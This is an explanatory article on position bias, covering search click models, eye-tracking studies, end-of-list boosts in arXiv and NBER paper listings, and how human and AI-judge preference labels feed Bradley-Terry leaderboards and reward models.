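# Do both ends of a list get extra attention? Position bias in clicks, human preference labels and AI judges

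## What is being compared when clicks, human ratings and AI verdicts are set side by side?

Position bias occurs when an item's place in the display, rather than its content, changes how often people or machines choose it. It has long mattered to search companies because they use clicks to learn which results people want, and a result near the top of the page gets some of its clicks simply for being there. Models of these clicks usually assume that attention declines down the page. *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) compares several explanations of the bias. In one of them, the cascade model, a user reads the results in order and leaves at the first worthwhile one, so no result can have more readers than the one above it.

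The preprint server arXiv announces new physics papers in a list each weekday. Haque and Ginsparg's *Last but not Least* (2010) found that, in some fields, papers near the bottom of the list got more readers at the time and more citations years later than those in the middle.

AI developers now also depend on choices from lists, mostly very short ones. A person or a language model picks the better of two chatbot answers, and millions of these picks shape how later chatbots behave and where they stand in public rankings. If the end of a list gets extra attention, these picks might reflect it, depending on what each kind of choice records.

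### A click, a rating and a verdict

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked participants, among other tasks, to find the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. Suppose a searcher types the name into Google, gets ten results and clicks on the third. The log records the query, the ten results in order and the click, but not whether the searcher read the first two results or looked at any below the third. To find out what participants had looked at, the researchers tracked their eyes and counted fixations, moments of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which the gaze rests on one spot.

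Search engines also sort results by their own estimate of relevance, so the top result is often the most relevant one, and a raw click log can't be used to tell whether people clicked it for its position or its relevance. To separate the two effects, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two results for some participants and reversed the whole page for others.

A human rating, as AI developers usually collect it, starts with a prompt and two responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which a user asks what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A offers three variations on "increasing the money supply". Assistant B explains what may happen to interest rates, inflation and employment. If a rater prefers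 B, the record contains the prompt, both responses and that choice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes such a record as (x, y1, y2, Z), where Z is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 if the second.

Interfaces differ in how much they let a rater express. On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the public site that Zheng and colleagues introduced, visitors put their own question to two anonymous models, vote, and only then learn the models' names. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and eight-point scales that don't allow a tie. Trainers commonly reduce ratings on either scale to a choice between A and B.

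An AI judge is a language model that does the rater's job. Developers give it a single text containing instructions, the question, answer A and answer B, with each answer between a pair of markers. Zheng and colleagues instructed the judge to write a short explanation, then give a verdict for A, for B or for a tie, and to ignore the order of the answers. On the bond question, OpenAI's GPT-4 faulted A for repetition and preferred B as more helpful and detailed. The resulting record is the same as the human rater's, except that it includes an explanation.

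Position means something different in each case. On a results page, it is a result's rank in a list read from top to bottom. A human rater may see the responses side by side or one above the other, and can go back and forth between them. For an AI judge, position is whether a response comes earlier or later in a single string of text. The available choices also differ. A searcher can click on one result, several or none, while a rater or an AI judge has to pick a winner or, where the format allows it, declare a tie.

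### How choices become scores

A judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better is a pairwise comparison. When a rater or a judge picks from three or more candidates, or ranks them, the judgment is listwise. One comparison tells a developer very little, and the usual way of turning many of them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for its quality and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two such numbers. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

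P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their scores, a − b. If the scores are equal, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the odds.

Leaderboards rescale these scores into points. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates AI models by human votes, a gap of 100 points means the higher model should win 64 per cent of the votes between the two, provided their answers do not differ in style. In the formula, that gap is a difference of about 0.58, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.58) ≈ 0.64. If a third model is another 100 points lower, the top model should beat it 76 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. As Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, one score per model fixes how often any model should beat any other. In the usual fitting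 procedure, described in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), each vote is entered as a pair of models and a 1 or a 0 for the outcome, and a program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

A reward model applies the same formula as a leaderboard, but to single responses instead of whole models. As Lambert describes it, developers add a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and a response. For each labelled pair, they score the two responses separately and use the formula to calculate the probability of the rater's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen response scores 0.58 above the rejected one, the penalty is −log 0.64, or about 0.45. Had the rater chosen the other response, it would have been −log 0.36,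 or about 1.02. Training adjusts the model to shrink the average penalty, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected ones down. The finished reward model can score responses that nobody has rated, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several drafts.

Neither use of the formula has a term for the order of the responses. A reward model scores each response separately, without regard to its position. If raters tend to prefer the response they see first, that preference enters the fit as apparent quality or as noise. An analyst can add an order term, a constant in the log-odds for the response shown first, much as *RSI Arena* includes terms for style because people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers.

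Some labels begin as rankings of several responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the trainers then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, as Lambert recounts. A list of four yields six pairs and a list of nine yields 36. After the split, a response's place in the original list is lost unless someone stores it separately.

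AI judges can supply the labels from which a reward model learns, or they can replace the reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, accordingly distinguish reward models that output only a score from those that write a critique. AI judges are attractive largely because they cost less. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that holds for position too, individual raters' position biases may partly cancel out across a large group, whereas a single biased AI judge would repeat its bias from pair to pair.

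### Looking, weighing and favouring

An item's position in a list can affect how people treat it in several ways. They may never look at it, they may look but give its content less weight, or they may give it credit for its position regardless of its content.

Writers on search and writers on AI judges use "position bias" to mean different things. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020), a thesis on search, uses the term only for the fact that users are more likely to examine higher-ranked items. It calls users' tendency to assume that top items are relevant, even when they are not, "trust bias", a term Joachims and colleagues had already used. Zheng and colleagues define position bias as a judge's propensity to favour certain positions, which is much closer to what the search literature means by trust bias. A finding of "position bias" in one field may therefore have no bearing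 on such a finding in the other.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, work with a click model that keeps the parts separate. It builds on the examination hypothesis, which *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits to Richardson and colleagues and on which a click requires that the user examine a result and find it relevant, but it lets users be wrong about relevance. For a given rank, let L be the chance that a user looks at the item there. Let H be the chance that a user who looks at a relevant item takes it to be relevant, and F the chance that a user who looks at an irrelevant item makes the same judgment. If g is the chance that the item really is relevant, then

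P(click) = L × [H × g + F × (1 − g)] = L × (H − F) × g + L × F.

L represents looking. H − F measures sensitivity to content, and if it falls to zero, good and bad items do equally well. The last term, L × F, represents the clicks an item gets regardless of its relevance. If H and F rise together while their difference stays the same, the position itself is adding clicks.

The table uses invented figures to show how differently these behave. It gives the chance of a click on a relevant item and on an irrelevant one, and the average chance if half of all items are relevant.

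| What happens at this rank | Relevant item | Irrelevant item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (L = 1, H = 0.9, F = 0.1) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Users look half as often (L = 0.5) | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Content counts for less (H = 0.6, F = 0.4) | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Users favour the place (H = 1.0, F = 0.2) | 100% | 20% | 60% |

An analyst who sees only the average would not notice that users in that row have lost sensitivity to content, even though they make far more mistakes. If the average is lower at one rank than at another, fewer people may have looked there, or people may have looked at both equally often and favoured the other.

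Attention is less closely tied to choice when a rater compares two responses than when a user clicks on a search result. Being seen can only help a search result, because nobody clicks on a result they haven't seen. A rater has to pick a winner, and careful reading may reveal an error as easily as a merit. If a rater studies the first response and skims the second, an excellent first response will probably win more often than it otherwise would, and a sloppy one will probably lose more often. Over many pairs, the first position may gain no advantage, so evidence that people read it more closely doesn't by itself show that they favour it.

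Carelessness does not have to favour a position either. Liu and colleagues propose a model in which an annotator judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest by tossing a coin. If a careful reader would choose response A 80 per cent of the time, and the annotator is careful with 70 per cent of pairs, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 per cent of the time, whether it comes first or second. If the annotator instead always chooses the first response when careless, A wins 86 per cent of the time when it comes first and 56 per cent when it comes second. The annotator is equally careless in both cases, and only a swap test, which presents the same pair in both orders, would reveal the difference.

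An AI judge has no gaze to track, because the whole text goes into the model. To detect the nearest equivalent to skimming, researchers would have to rewrite one of the two responses and check whether the verdict hardly changes.

### Primacy, recency and the U shape

Primacy is an advantage for the first items in a list, and recency is an advantage for the last. The terms come from memory research, where people tend to recall the items at both ends of a list best. Haque and Ginsparg mention this parallel cautiously. Someone scanning a list of new papers can open one immediately and return to the list later in the day, so the task is rather different from recalling a list that is no longer visible.

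A U-shaped pattern of choices means that the first and last positions both do better than the middle ones. An end-of-list boost is a weaker claim, because it requires only that the last item or items do better than the trend down the list predicts. If five items take 40, 25, 16, 10 and 9 per cent of the choices, each item from the second to the fourth gets roughly five-eighths of the share of the one above it. The fifth would get about 6 per cent if that trend continued, so its 9 per cent shows a boost. But it is still the least chosen item, so the pattern is not U-shaped. Shares of 30, 18, 12, 16 and 24 per cent would form a U-shaped pattern.

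Neither pattern alone shows whether people looked harder at the last item or just favoured it. Both patterns need a list of at least three items, because a rater or a judge choosing between two responses sees a first and a last but no middle.

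## Does the examination hypothesis require attention to fall with rank?

It does not. The hypothesis requires only that a user examine a result and find it relevant before clicking. That attention falls from the top of the page down is a further claim, and researchers have added it in several ways. Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, credit the formal statement of the hypothesis to Craswell's 2008 paper. For a result at rank k,

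P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant).

Here, a result is "relevant" if someone who looks at its title and snippet finds it worth clicking, even if the page turns out not to be useful.

Suppose a page has three results, A, B and C, with relevance 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Every user examines the first rank, 40 per cent examine the second and 60 per cent examine the third. Multiplying relevance by examination gives click rates of 60, 20 and 24 per cent. The formula still holds when the last rank gets more attention than the one above it. But the same click rates also fit a page on which attention falls steadily and C is more relevant than B.

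| | A at rank 1 | B at rank 2 | C at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate in the log | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Attention rises at the end: examination × relevance | 1.0 × 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.4 |
| Attention falls throughout: examination × relevance | 1.0 × 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.6 |

An analyst who only sees the results in this order can't tell which account is right, but swapping B and C would show it. If attention rises at the end, C gets 16 per cent at rank 2 and B gets 30 per cent at rank 3. If attention falls throughout, C gets 30 per cent at rank 2 and B gets 16 per cent at rank 3.

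The simplest click model built on this product is the position-based model, in which the chance of examination depends only on rank. As described by Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues (2017) in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, it has a separate examination probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, for each of the K positions in a list, so it can represent an end-of-list boost without alteration. Only the ratios between these probabilities matter in practice, because halving all of them and doubling every relevance leaves the click rates unchanged. Analysts therefore usually set the first rank to 1. Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Position-Based Model*, count the position-based model among the two most widely adopted click models for predicting from old logs how a new ranking would perform.

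### Where the decline comes in

The decline in attention often appears in the description of the model but not in its equation. In *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, Chapelle and Zhang (2009) introduce position models by saying that the probability of examination "decays by rank". However, their formula has a separate number for each rank, and they fit those numbers to a click log.

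Zoghi and colleagues note that examination often falls with rank in practice, and they explicitly list "decreasing examination" among their formal assumptions, meaning that in any list, users examine no position more than a position above it. They need this assumption to prove their guarantee for BatchRank, an algorithm that tries items in random places, learns from the clicks which ones attract users most, and ranks them from most to least attractive. That order is guaranteed to collect the most clicks only if attention never rises down the list. In the example where attention rises at the end, the order A, B, C yields 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.24 = 1.04 clicks per page, while A, C, B yields 0.60 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 1.06, so the second most attractive item belongs in last place.

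In the cascade model nobody has to assume the decline, because it follows from reading from the top and stopping at the first click. Let a₁ be the chance that the first result attracts a click from someone who examines it, a₂ the same chance for the second, and so on. To reach rank k, a user must have passed over everything above it, so

P(examined at rank k) = (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₖ₋₁).

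Each step down the page multiplies the probability of examination by a number no greater than 1, so the probability never rises. It stays the same only after a result that nobody would click. For A, B and C, the examination probabilities are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the click rates are 60, 20 and 8 per cent.

In any model where a user can reach a result only through the one above it, attention can't increase down the list, because everyone who examined the lower result also examined the higher one. This holds whether or not users stop at their first click. Later models relaxed that stopping rule but kept the reading order. In the dependent click model, which Srikant and colleagues summarise, a user who clicks may carry on down the page, with a probability that varies by rank. In Chapelle and Zhang's own model, users leave once a page they have opened satisfies them, and until then they have a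 fixed chance of giving up at each step. The model predicted clicks in a British search log best when that chance was 10 per cent. Whatever clicks it was fitted to, neither model could show users reading the last result more than the one above it.

Much therefore depends on whether people read in order. Chapelle and Zhang found clicks out of page order in roughly 3 per cent of sessions, and discarded them. In *Web Search Engine Evaluation Using Clickthrough Data and a User Model*, Dupret, Murdock and Piwowarski (2007) found only sequential selections in more than 91 per cent of over ten million sessions. But many sessions have only one click, which can't be out of order. Sessions with two choices are a harder test. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, studied Thumbtack, a site for finding plumbers, cleaners and other professionals.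 Customers who contacted exactly two professionals from the same list contacted the lower one first about 30 per cent of the time. However, comparing professionals to hire may well involve more going back and forth than looking up a fact.

### Models that let users skip

Dupret and Piwowarski's user browsing model drops the assumption that users examine every result on the way down. The probability that a user examines a result depends on its rank and on the rank of the last click above it, if there was one. A page of ten results has 55 such combinations, and an analyst can estimate a separate probability for each. Users still move down the list, but they may skip the ninth result and look at the tenth, so the estimated probability can rise at the end.

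An earlier version by Dupret and colleagues used only the distance from the last click, because it assumed that people give up after a long run of unattractive snippets. Averaged over the log, the estimated chance of considering a result fell roughly exponentially from the first rank to the tenth. This is evidence of a steep general decline, but poor evidence about the last rank, because a model based on distance has no separate term for the bottom of the page and would tend to smooth out any extra attention there.

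Srikant and colleagues raise a more general problem with inferring attention from clicks. Some people who search for "Canon S90" are ready to buy the camera, while others are just starting to read about it. A buyer who clicks the first advertisement is also more likely to want the second. A model that holds relevance constant will count the extra clicks on the second advertisement as extra attention. The researchers tested this on advertisements that had a click somewhere below them, so the user had very probably looked at them. Relative to expectation, these advertisements got 2.69 times as many clicks when the user had also clicked something above. If relevance were constant, the ratio should have been close to 1. An examination curve from the user browsing model may therefore reflect a fair amount of what users wanted as well as where they looked.

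Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010), in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*, changed a different part of the position-based model by giving each query its own attention curve. Someone who types "cnn" expects one particular site at the top, while someone with a broader question may go through the whole page. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

log(click rate) = log(relevance) + log(position effect),

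and each result that has appeared at a given rank supplies one such equation. The equations can be solved together only if enough results have moved between ranks to link all the positions. In a month's log from a commercial search engine, with 128,211 queries, this held for 2,614.

Gollapudi and Panigrahy grouped these queries by how quickly attention fell, found that nearly all the groups had curves of much the same shape, and combined them into one. Converted back from logarithms, with the first rank at 1, the combined curve falls to 0.37 at the sixth rank and 0.29 at the ninth, then rises to 0.31 at the tenth. They stretched or flattened the curve for each query, so its value at the sixth rank is about 0.0001 for "yahoofinance" and 0.93 for "brain tumor symptoms".

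This published examination curve rises at the end of the page, by about 5 per cent of its value at the ninth rank. There are two reasons to be cautious about the rise. The results changed places during the search engine's normal operation, so the engine may have moved some results when their relevance had also changed. The researchers also dropped every combination of result and rank that had no clicks. These combinations are likely to be most common at the bottom of the page, so leaving them out may have raised that end of the curve.

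Chapelle and Zhang dispute the idea of query-specific attention. They argue that clicks fall quickly for "cnn" because the first result is usually excellent and few people need another. On this view, the query type has no effect of its own, and a model that accounts for how users react to good results can use a single browsing rule for all queries.

More recent work has moved from lists to grids, such as the homepage of Google's Chrome Web Store, where the "next" extension may be to the right or below. For such pages, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, built a neural network in which the examination of one item can depend on every other item and position. Position numbers serve only as labels, so the network has no built-in assumption that position 2 is nearer to position 1 than to position 20, and any decline in examination, or any boost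 at the end, has to come from the data. In live tests with millions of users, it did significantly better than the comparison models.

### Estimating the curve by shuffling

The cleanest way to find an attention curve is to shuffle the whole page of search results at random. Every rank then receives results of the same average quality, so under the position-based model the click rates directly show the shape of the attention curve. However, users see a great many bad pages. Demsyn-Jones adds that people who notice a random order may stop trusting it and read differently, in which case the experiment would measure a habit it had created. *Estimating Clickthrough Bias in the Cascade Model* (Chandar and Carterette, 2018) points out that existing estimators miss the effect of how relevant the higher-ranked results are. If that effect is large, no single attention curve describes the page, and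 shuffling gives an average over the mixture of results the experiment happened to show.

Craswell and Taylor altered the rankings of a major search engine, recorded how clicks changed, and compared four hypotheses about the cause, along with a logistic regression. Two simple position models did badly. One assumes that some users click on the first rank regardless of what is there, and the other assumes that attention decays with rank. The cascade model best explained clicks at early ranks.

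Because the result is restricted to early ranks, it supports top-to-bottom reading near the top of the page, where most clicks fall, but doesn't show how people read the bottom. Attention can also fall with rank on average even though simple decay fits poorly, because the attention each result gets may depend so heavily on the results above it that one fixed curve predicts clicks badly.

A gentler method is to swap only two results at a time. Take the ratio

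(sum of the two results' click rates at the upper rank) / (sum of their click rates at the lower rank).

Both sums contain the same two relevances, which cancel, leaving the ratio of attention at the two ranks. In the three-result example, B and C get 20 and 16 per cent at rank 2, and 30 and 24 per cent at rank 3. The ratio of the sums is 36/54, or two-thirds, which correctly recovers 0.4/0.6. If attention fell throughout, the ratio would be 50/40, or 1.25. Multiplying the ratios for neighbouring ranks gives the whole curve.

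Demsyn-Jones ran this procedure on half of Thumbtack's traffic and measured whether customers contacted the professionals listed. Each search in that half had one of eleven pairs marked for swapping: positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on to 10 and 11, plus 11 and 19. The proportion of visitors who contacted anyone fell by about 0.5 per cent, which the company could tolerate. The estimated curve dropped sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off. It fell at every step until the end of the first page, where position 10 was slightly higher than position 9. Demsyn-Jones had expected this rise because raw contact rates also rose at the bottom of pages, and had chosen position 19 for the longer swap because position 20 seemed likely to have a similar advantage.

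Because the searches with a swap were chosen at random, better professionals at position 10 can't account for the difference. This makes it stronger evidence than Gollapudi and Panigrahy's curve, although the effect is again small. It is much less clear that the extra contacts came from extra attention. Thumbtack records how far each visitor scrolls, and even when at least ten professionals had appeared on the screen, contact rates fell more steeply down the list than the company's estimate of quality. Either visitors scrolled past people without considering them, or they favoured higher positions for some other reason. A swap measures the whole effect of position on choice, so calling the result an examination curve assumes the position-based model.

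In 2026, Knyazev and colleagues still describe estimating these curves as a known challenge. Experiments that move items can harm the user's experience too much, and methods that use existing logs are often not accurate enough. For their estimator, the analyst specifies how far off the value for each rank might be, and the estimator relies less on clicks from ranks where the error could be large.

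### What eye-tracking shows about the lower ranks

Eye-tracking measures examination more directly than clicks do. When Joachims and colleagues showed students ordinary Google results pages, the first two results got nearly equal attention, although the first got far more clicks. Attention then dropped, with a break around the sixth or seventh rank. Usually only the first five or six results were visible without scrolling. Fewer people looked below that point, but attention was more even among those lower results than among the higher ones. The researchers suggest that rank matters less once a user has started to scroll, a change that a single smooth decay curve would not capture.

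The same recordings don't fit the strict cascade model well. Before clicking the first result, 57 per cent of users had looked at the second, which under that model they shouldn't have reached. Before clicking the fifth, only 55 per cent had looked at the first, when all of them should have. Some of the missing looks are tracker errors, since the tracker also missed some looks at the result users clicked. On average, users did view the page from top to bottom, but they sometimes skipped results or glanced ahead.

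People may not read low-ranked results even when one of them contains the answer. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, people took longer to find the target and found it less often when it was low on the first page, partly because they rarely looked that far down. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked 36 people on a newer page layout, with an AI-written overview above the ten links. The overview drew significantly more engagement than the links, the top left of the page still attracted the most attention, and people scanned the links much as earlier studies describe.

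Reversing the results shows how far attention depends on what is at the top. When Joachims and colleagues did this, participants looked at more results, and the average rank of a click was 4.03 instead of 2.66. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. Only five people with usable recordings saw the reversed pages. A related study, *In Google we trust* by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), found that students also looked harder at degraded rankings but still strongly favoured higher-ranked results when choosing.

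In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) tested a similar reversal with 30 students using a simulated Google. In the usual order, Google's top result got 70 per cent of first clicks and its tenth result got 2 per cent. When the order was reversed, the top result got 10 per cent at the bottom of the list and the tenth got 41 per cent at the top.

These figures roughly test the position-based model. If attention depended on rank alone, moving any result from first place to last should cut its clicks by the same factor. The top result kept about a seventh of its clicks and the tenth result about a twentieth. First clicks are not quite the same as click rates, because a first click on one result rules out a first click on the others, but the difference is in the direction that the cascade model predicts. Most people never reach the tenth result in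 its usual place because the nine above it are better, but more keep going when the top result has been moved to the bottom, below nine worse ones.

One reversal experiment found high attention at both ends of the list. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski tested 25 German students in 2016, split between normal, swapped and reversed pages. On the reversed pages, fixations were spread fairly evenly across the ten results, with one peak at the top and another at the bottom. About half of the participants clicked the last result, while on normal pages nobody clicked any of the last five.

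This is weak evidence of an end-of-list boost. The last result on a reversed page is the one Google ranked first, so people may have spent longer on it because it was good. Fixation counts also don't separate whether someone looked at a snippet from how long they read it. In the researchers' statistical model, relevance influenced clicks much more than position did.

The bottom result may have done so much better here than in the experiment by Keane and colleagues because the German students couldn't change the query. They had one fixed page for each task, so they had little choice but to read on to the end. Keane's students could run as many queries as they liked, so they could leave a poor page and search again.

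## Where has a boost for the last item been measured?

A list whose last item is no better than the others is a fairer test than a reversed results page. Researchers have reported a boost for last place in daily announcements of physics papers, emailed lists of economics papers, links on restaurant websites and a list of hotels. Most counted clicks, downloads or final choices, which measure how much an item gains from coming last but not how closely people read it.

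### Physics papers in order of arrival

arXiv includes papers received by 16:00 US Eastern time on a weekday in that evening's list and holds later ones for the next. Papers appear roughly in order of arrival, so the first usually arrived soon after one deadline and the last shortly before the next. Each entry includes the full abstract, and Haque and Ginsparg (2009) point out that a reader with an ordinary browser window sees only the first two entries without scrolling. They also note that after that day, nothing in the archive shows a paper's position in the list.

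For their 2010 paper, Haque and Ginsparg used lists from 2002 to 2004 in two fields of theoretical particle physics: hep-th, which is more mathematical, and hep-ph, which is closer to experiment. They left out lists of fewer than seven papers, which left about 720 lists in hep-th, averaging 13 papers, and 750 in hep-ph, averaging 16. They compared median citations because a few famous papers can distort an average.

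Some authors submit just after the deadline to try to reach the top of the list. Haque and Ginsparg therefore separated first-place papers that arrived in the 20 minutes after the deadline from those that probably came first by chance. They also split last-place papers by whether they arrived in the final 20 minutes.

| Place in the list | Median citations, hep-th | Median citations, hep-ph |
|---|---|---|
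| First, submitted within 20 minutes after the deadline | 15 | 20 |
| First, submitted later | 11 | 12 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 |
| Last, submitted before the final 20 minutes | between 8 and 19.5 | 12 |
| Last, submitted in the final 20 minutes | 19.5 | 12 |

The better comparison uses papers that came first or last without their authors obviously aiming for those positions. In hep-ph, the first and last papers each had a median of 12 citations, twice that of the middle papers. In hep-th, both groups were also cited more than the middle papers. These differences were significant at the 1 per cent level.

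Among last-place hep-th papers, those submitted in the final 20 minutes did better still. Since they all had the same position, this further advantage must come from the papers or their authors. Submission time can therefore be a sign of quality, which makes it harder to attribute the rest of the gap to position.

Full-text downloads in the first few weeks also rose near the end of the list, though the first few papers were downloaded most. The effect at the end was weaker in astrophysics, where lists averaged 30 papers, and Haque and Ginsparg left that field out of their further analysis.

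Geography doesn't seem to explain the low point in the middle of the list. When Haque and Ginsparg removed papers from Asia, the median for the middle position stayed at 8 citations in hep-th and 6 in hep-ph. Those papers could have lowered the median because they tend to land mid-list, as the deadline falls in the middle of the night in East Asia, and they receive fewer citations. Across all positions, they had a median of 7 citations in hep-th and 6 in hep-ph, compared with 9 and 10 for papers from Europe and North America combined.

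Haque and Ginsparg's regional figures raise another doubt. Among North American papers in hep-th, those that came first by chance had a median of 12 citations and those in the middle had 11. Among European papers, the medians were 12 and 8. The deadline falls late in the evening in Western Europe, and they wonder whether physicists who habitually work at night write papers that attract more citations. Their comparison was for first place, but the same doubt applies to last place, because European authors whose papers arrive shortly before the deadline are also working in the evening.

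Some readers saw the last paper at the top, because arXiv had a second page that showed only titles and authors, in reverse order. Just under 20 per cent of web readers in the two fields used it. Part of the last paper's advantage may therefore be an ordinary first-place effect, but probably not all of it. If a fifth of readers had produced the entire boost, it should have been much smaller than the boost for first place, and in hep-ph the two were equal.

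Administrators sometimes moved papers, which allowed a more direct test. If position matters, papers that were due to come last but ended up in the middle should have fewer citations than those that stayed last. The medians strongly suggested this effect, but there were too few such papers for the result to be significant, even when Haque and Ginsparg counted everything outside the first three and last three places as the middle.

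### Economics papers in an email

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers every Monday. At the time of the study, the email had more than 23,000 subscribers. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) matched each paper's place in the 2013 and 2014 emails with its downloads and its "hits" (clicks from the email to the paper's web page). They used the 2012 and 2013 emails to study citations. The 2013 and 2014 lists had 7 to 45 papers, with an average of about 20.

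The order followed the papers' serial numbers, which the NBER assigned as its staff finished routine checks, such as whether the authors had disclosed their funding. Authors could not foresee how long this would take, and no author had ever asked the employee who compiled the list about its order. The order was not perfectly random, since each extra day of delay moved a paper up by about 0.9 places. However, papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to be near the top, and papers with longer delays did not get more citations.

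Feenberg and colleagues estimated how the logarithm of hits, downloads or citations changed with position. They compared each paper only with others in the same email and adjusted for the authors' publication record, field, day of submission and delay. Their fullest model has separate terms for first, second and last place, plus a constant change for each step down the list.

| Change in the logarithm | Hits | Downloads | Citations |
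|---|---|---|---|
| First place | +0.337 | +0.311 | +0.298 |
| Second place | +0.055 (not significant) | +0.088 (not significant) | +0.106 (not significant) |
| Last place | +0.164 | +0.226 | +0.049 (not significant) |
| Each step down the list | −0.012 | −0.011 | +0.007 (not significant) |

The last paper got about 18 per cent more hits than the trend predicts for its rank (a change of 0.164) and about 25 per cent more downloads (0.226). First place raised hits by about 40 per cent and downloads by about 36 per cent. The boost for last place was similar among readers with university email addresses (0.189 for hits and 0.224 for downloads), so it does not come from casual readers alone.

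The estimate for citations has a standard error of 0.114, so the data are compatible with an increase of 25 per cent but not with a doubling, which would be a change of 0.69. Yet hep-ph papers that came last by chance had twice as many citations as those in the middle. Citation habits differ between physics and economics, but the contrast is a reason to suspect that something other than position raised the figure in hep-ph.

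About half of the NBER's subscribers received emails listing only papers on topics they had chosen. A paper that comes last in the full email is also last in any shorter version that includes it, but a paper from the middle may end up first or last. This blurs the differences between positions, so the true effects are probably somewhat larger than the estimates.

In the 2015 version of the paper, Feenberg and colleagues checked in three ways whether differences in quality explained the advantage of first place in hits and downloads. They compared first-place papers with others submitted on the same day, then with second-place papers alone. They also adjusted for how many people had reached each paper by other routes, a good indication of its general appeal. The advantage remained in all three checks. The boost for last place has less support of this kind, although the same haphazard process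 decided which paper came last.

### Above the trend but below the middle

A boost above the trend does not always put the last paper ahead of the middle one, because the last paper is also further down the list. Feenberg and colleagues do not work out where the balance lies, but a rough calculation from their coefficients is possible. In a list of N papers, the last paper is about N/2 ranks below the middle. Its advantage over the middle paper in the logarithm of hits is therefore

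0.164 − 0.012 × N/2.

The last paper's advantage over the middle one falls to zero when N = 2 × 0.164 / 0.012, or about 27 papers. For downloads, the same calculation with 0.226 and 0.011 gives about 41. In shorter lists, the first and last papers both do better than the middle one, so the pattern is U-shaped. In longer lists, the last paper still does better than the one before it but worse than the middle one.

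| Papers in the list | Last paper's hits compared with the middle paper's | Last paper's downloads compared with the middle paper's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +11% | +19% |
| 20 | +4% | +12% |
| 30 | −2% | +6% |
| 45 | −10% | −2% |

In a list of 20 papers, close to the NBER's average length, the last paper gets only slightly more hits than the middle one. By the same coefficients, the first paper gets nearly 50 per cent more hits than the last.

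These break-even lengths are imprecise: sampling error in the last-place estimate alone means that the length for hits could be anywhere from about 12 to 43 papers. The calculation also assumes that each step down the list reduces hits by the same proportion. A simpler comparison in the 2015 version avoids this assumption by leaving the trend out of the model while keeping the other adjustments. In that comparison, papers in last place received 10 per cent more hits and 17 per cent more downloads than papers in the other places.

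Separate estimates for long and short lists suggest that the boost does not depend much on length, at least for hits. The last-place coefficient was 0.161 in emails with more than 20 papers and 0.147 in shorter ones. Length does affect how far the trend has fallen by the end of the list.

### Lists that researchers shuffled

Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018), in *Being in the Right Place*, ran an experiment with New Economics Papers, a free service that emails economists lists of new research in their subfields. An algorithm and volunteer editors normally put the papers expected to be most interesting near the top. Over five months, the researchers randomly selected 180 of 530 lists and shuffled the papers in each before it went out, without telling subscribers. The lists averaged 12.5 papers.

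| Place in the shuffled lists | Average downloads per paper |
|---|---|
| First | 7.33 |
| Second | 5.85 |
| Second from last | 5.02 |
| Last | 6.35 |
| All places | 5.16 |

The last paper on the list had 23 per cent more downloads than the average paper and 26 per cent more than the one just above it. Shuffling the list reduced the advantage of first place by about 30 per cent, presumably because the usual order had put good papers first. It had no significant effect on the advantage of last place.

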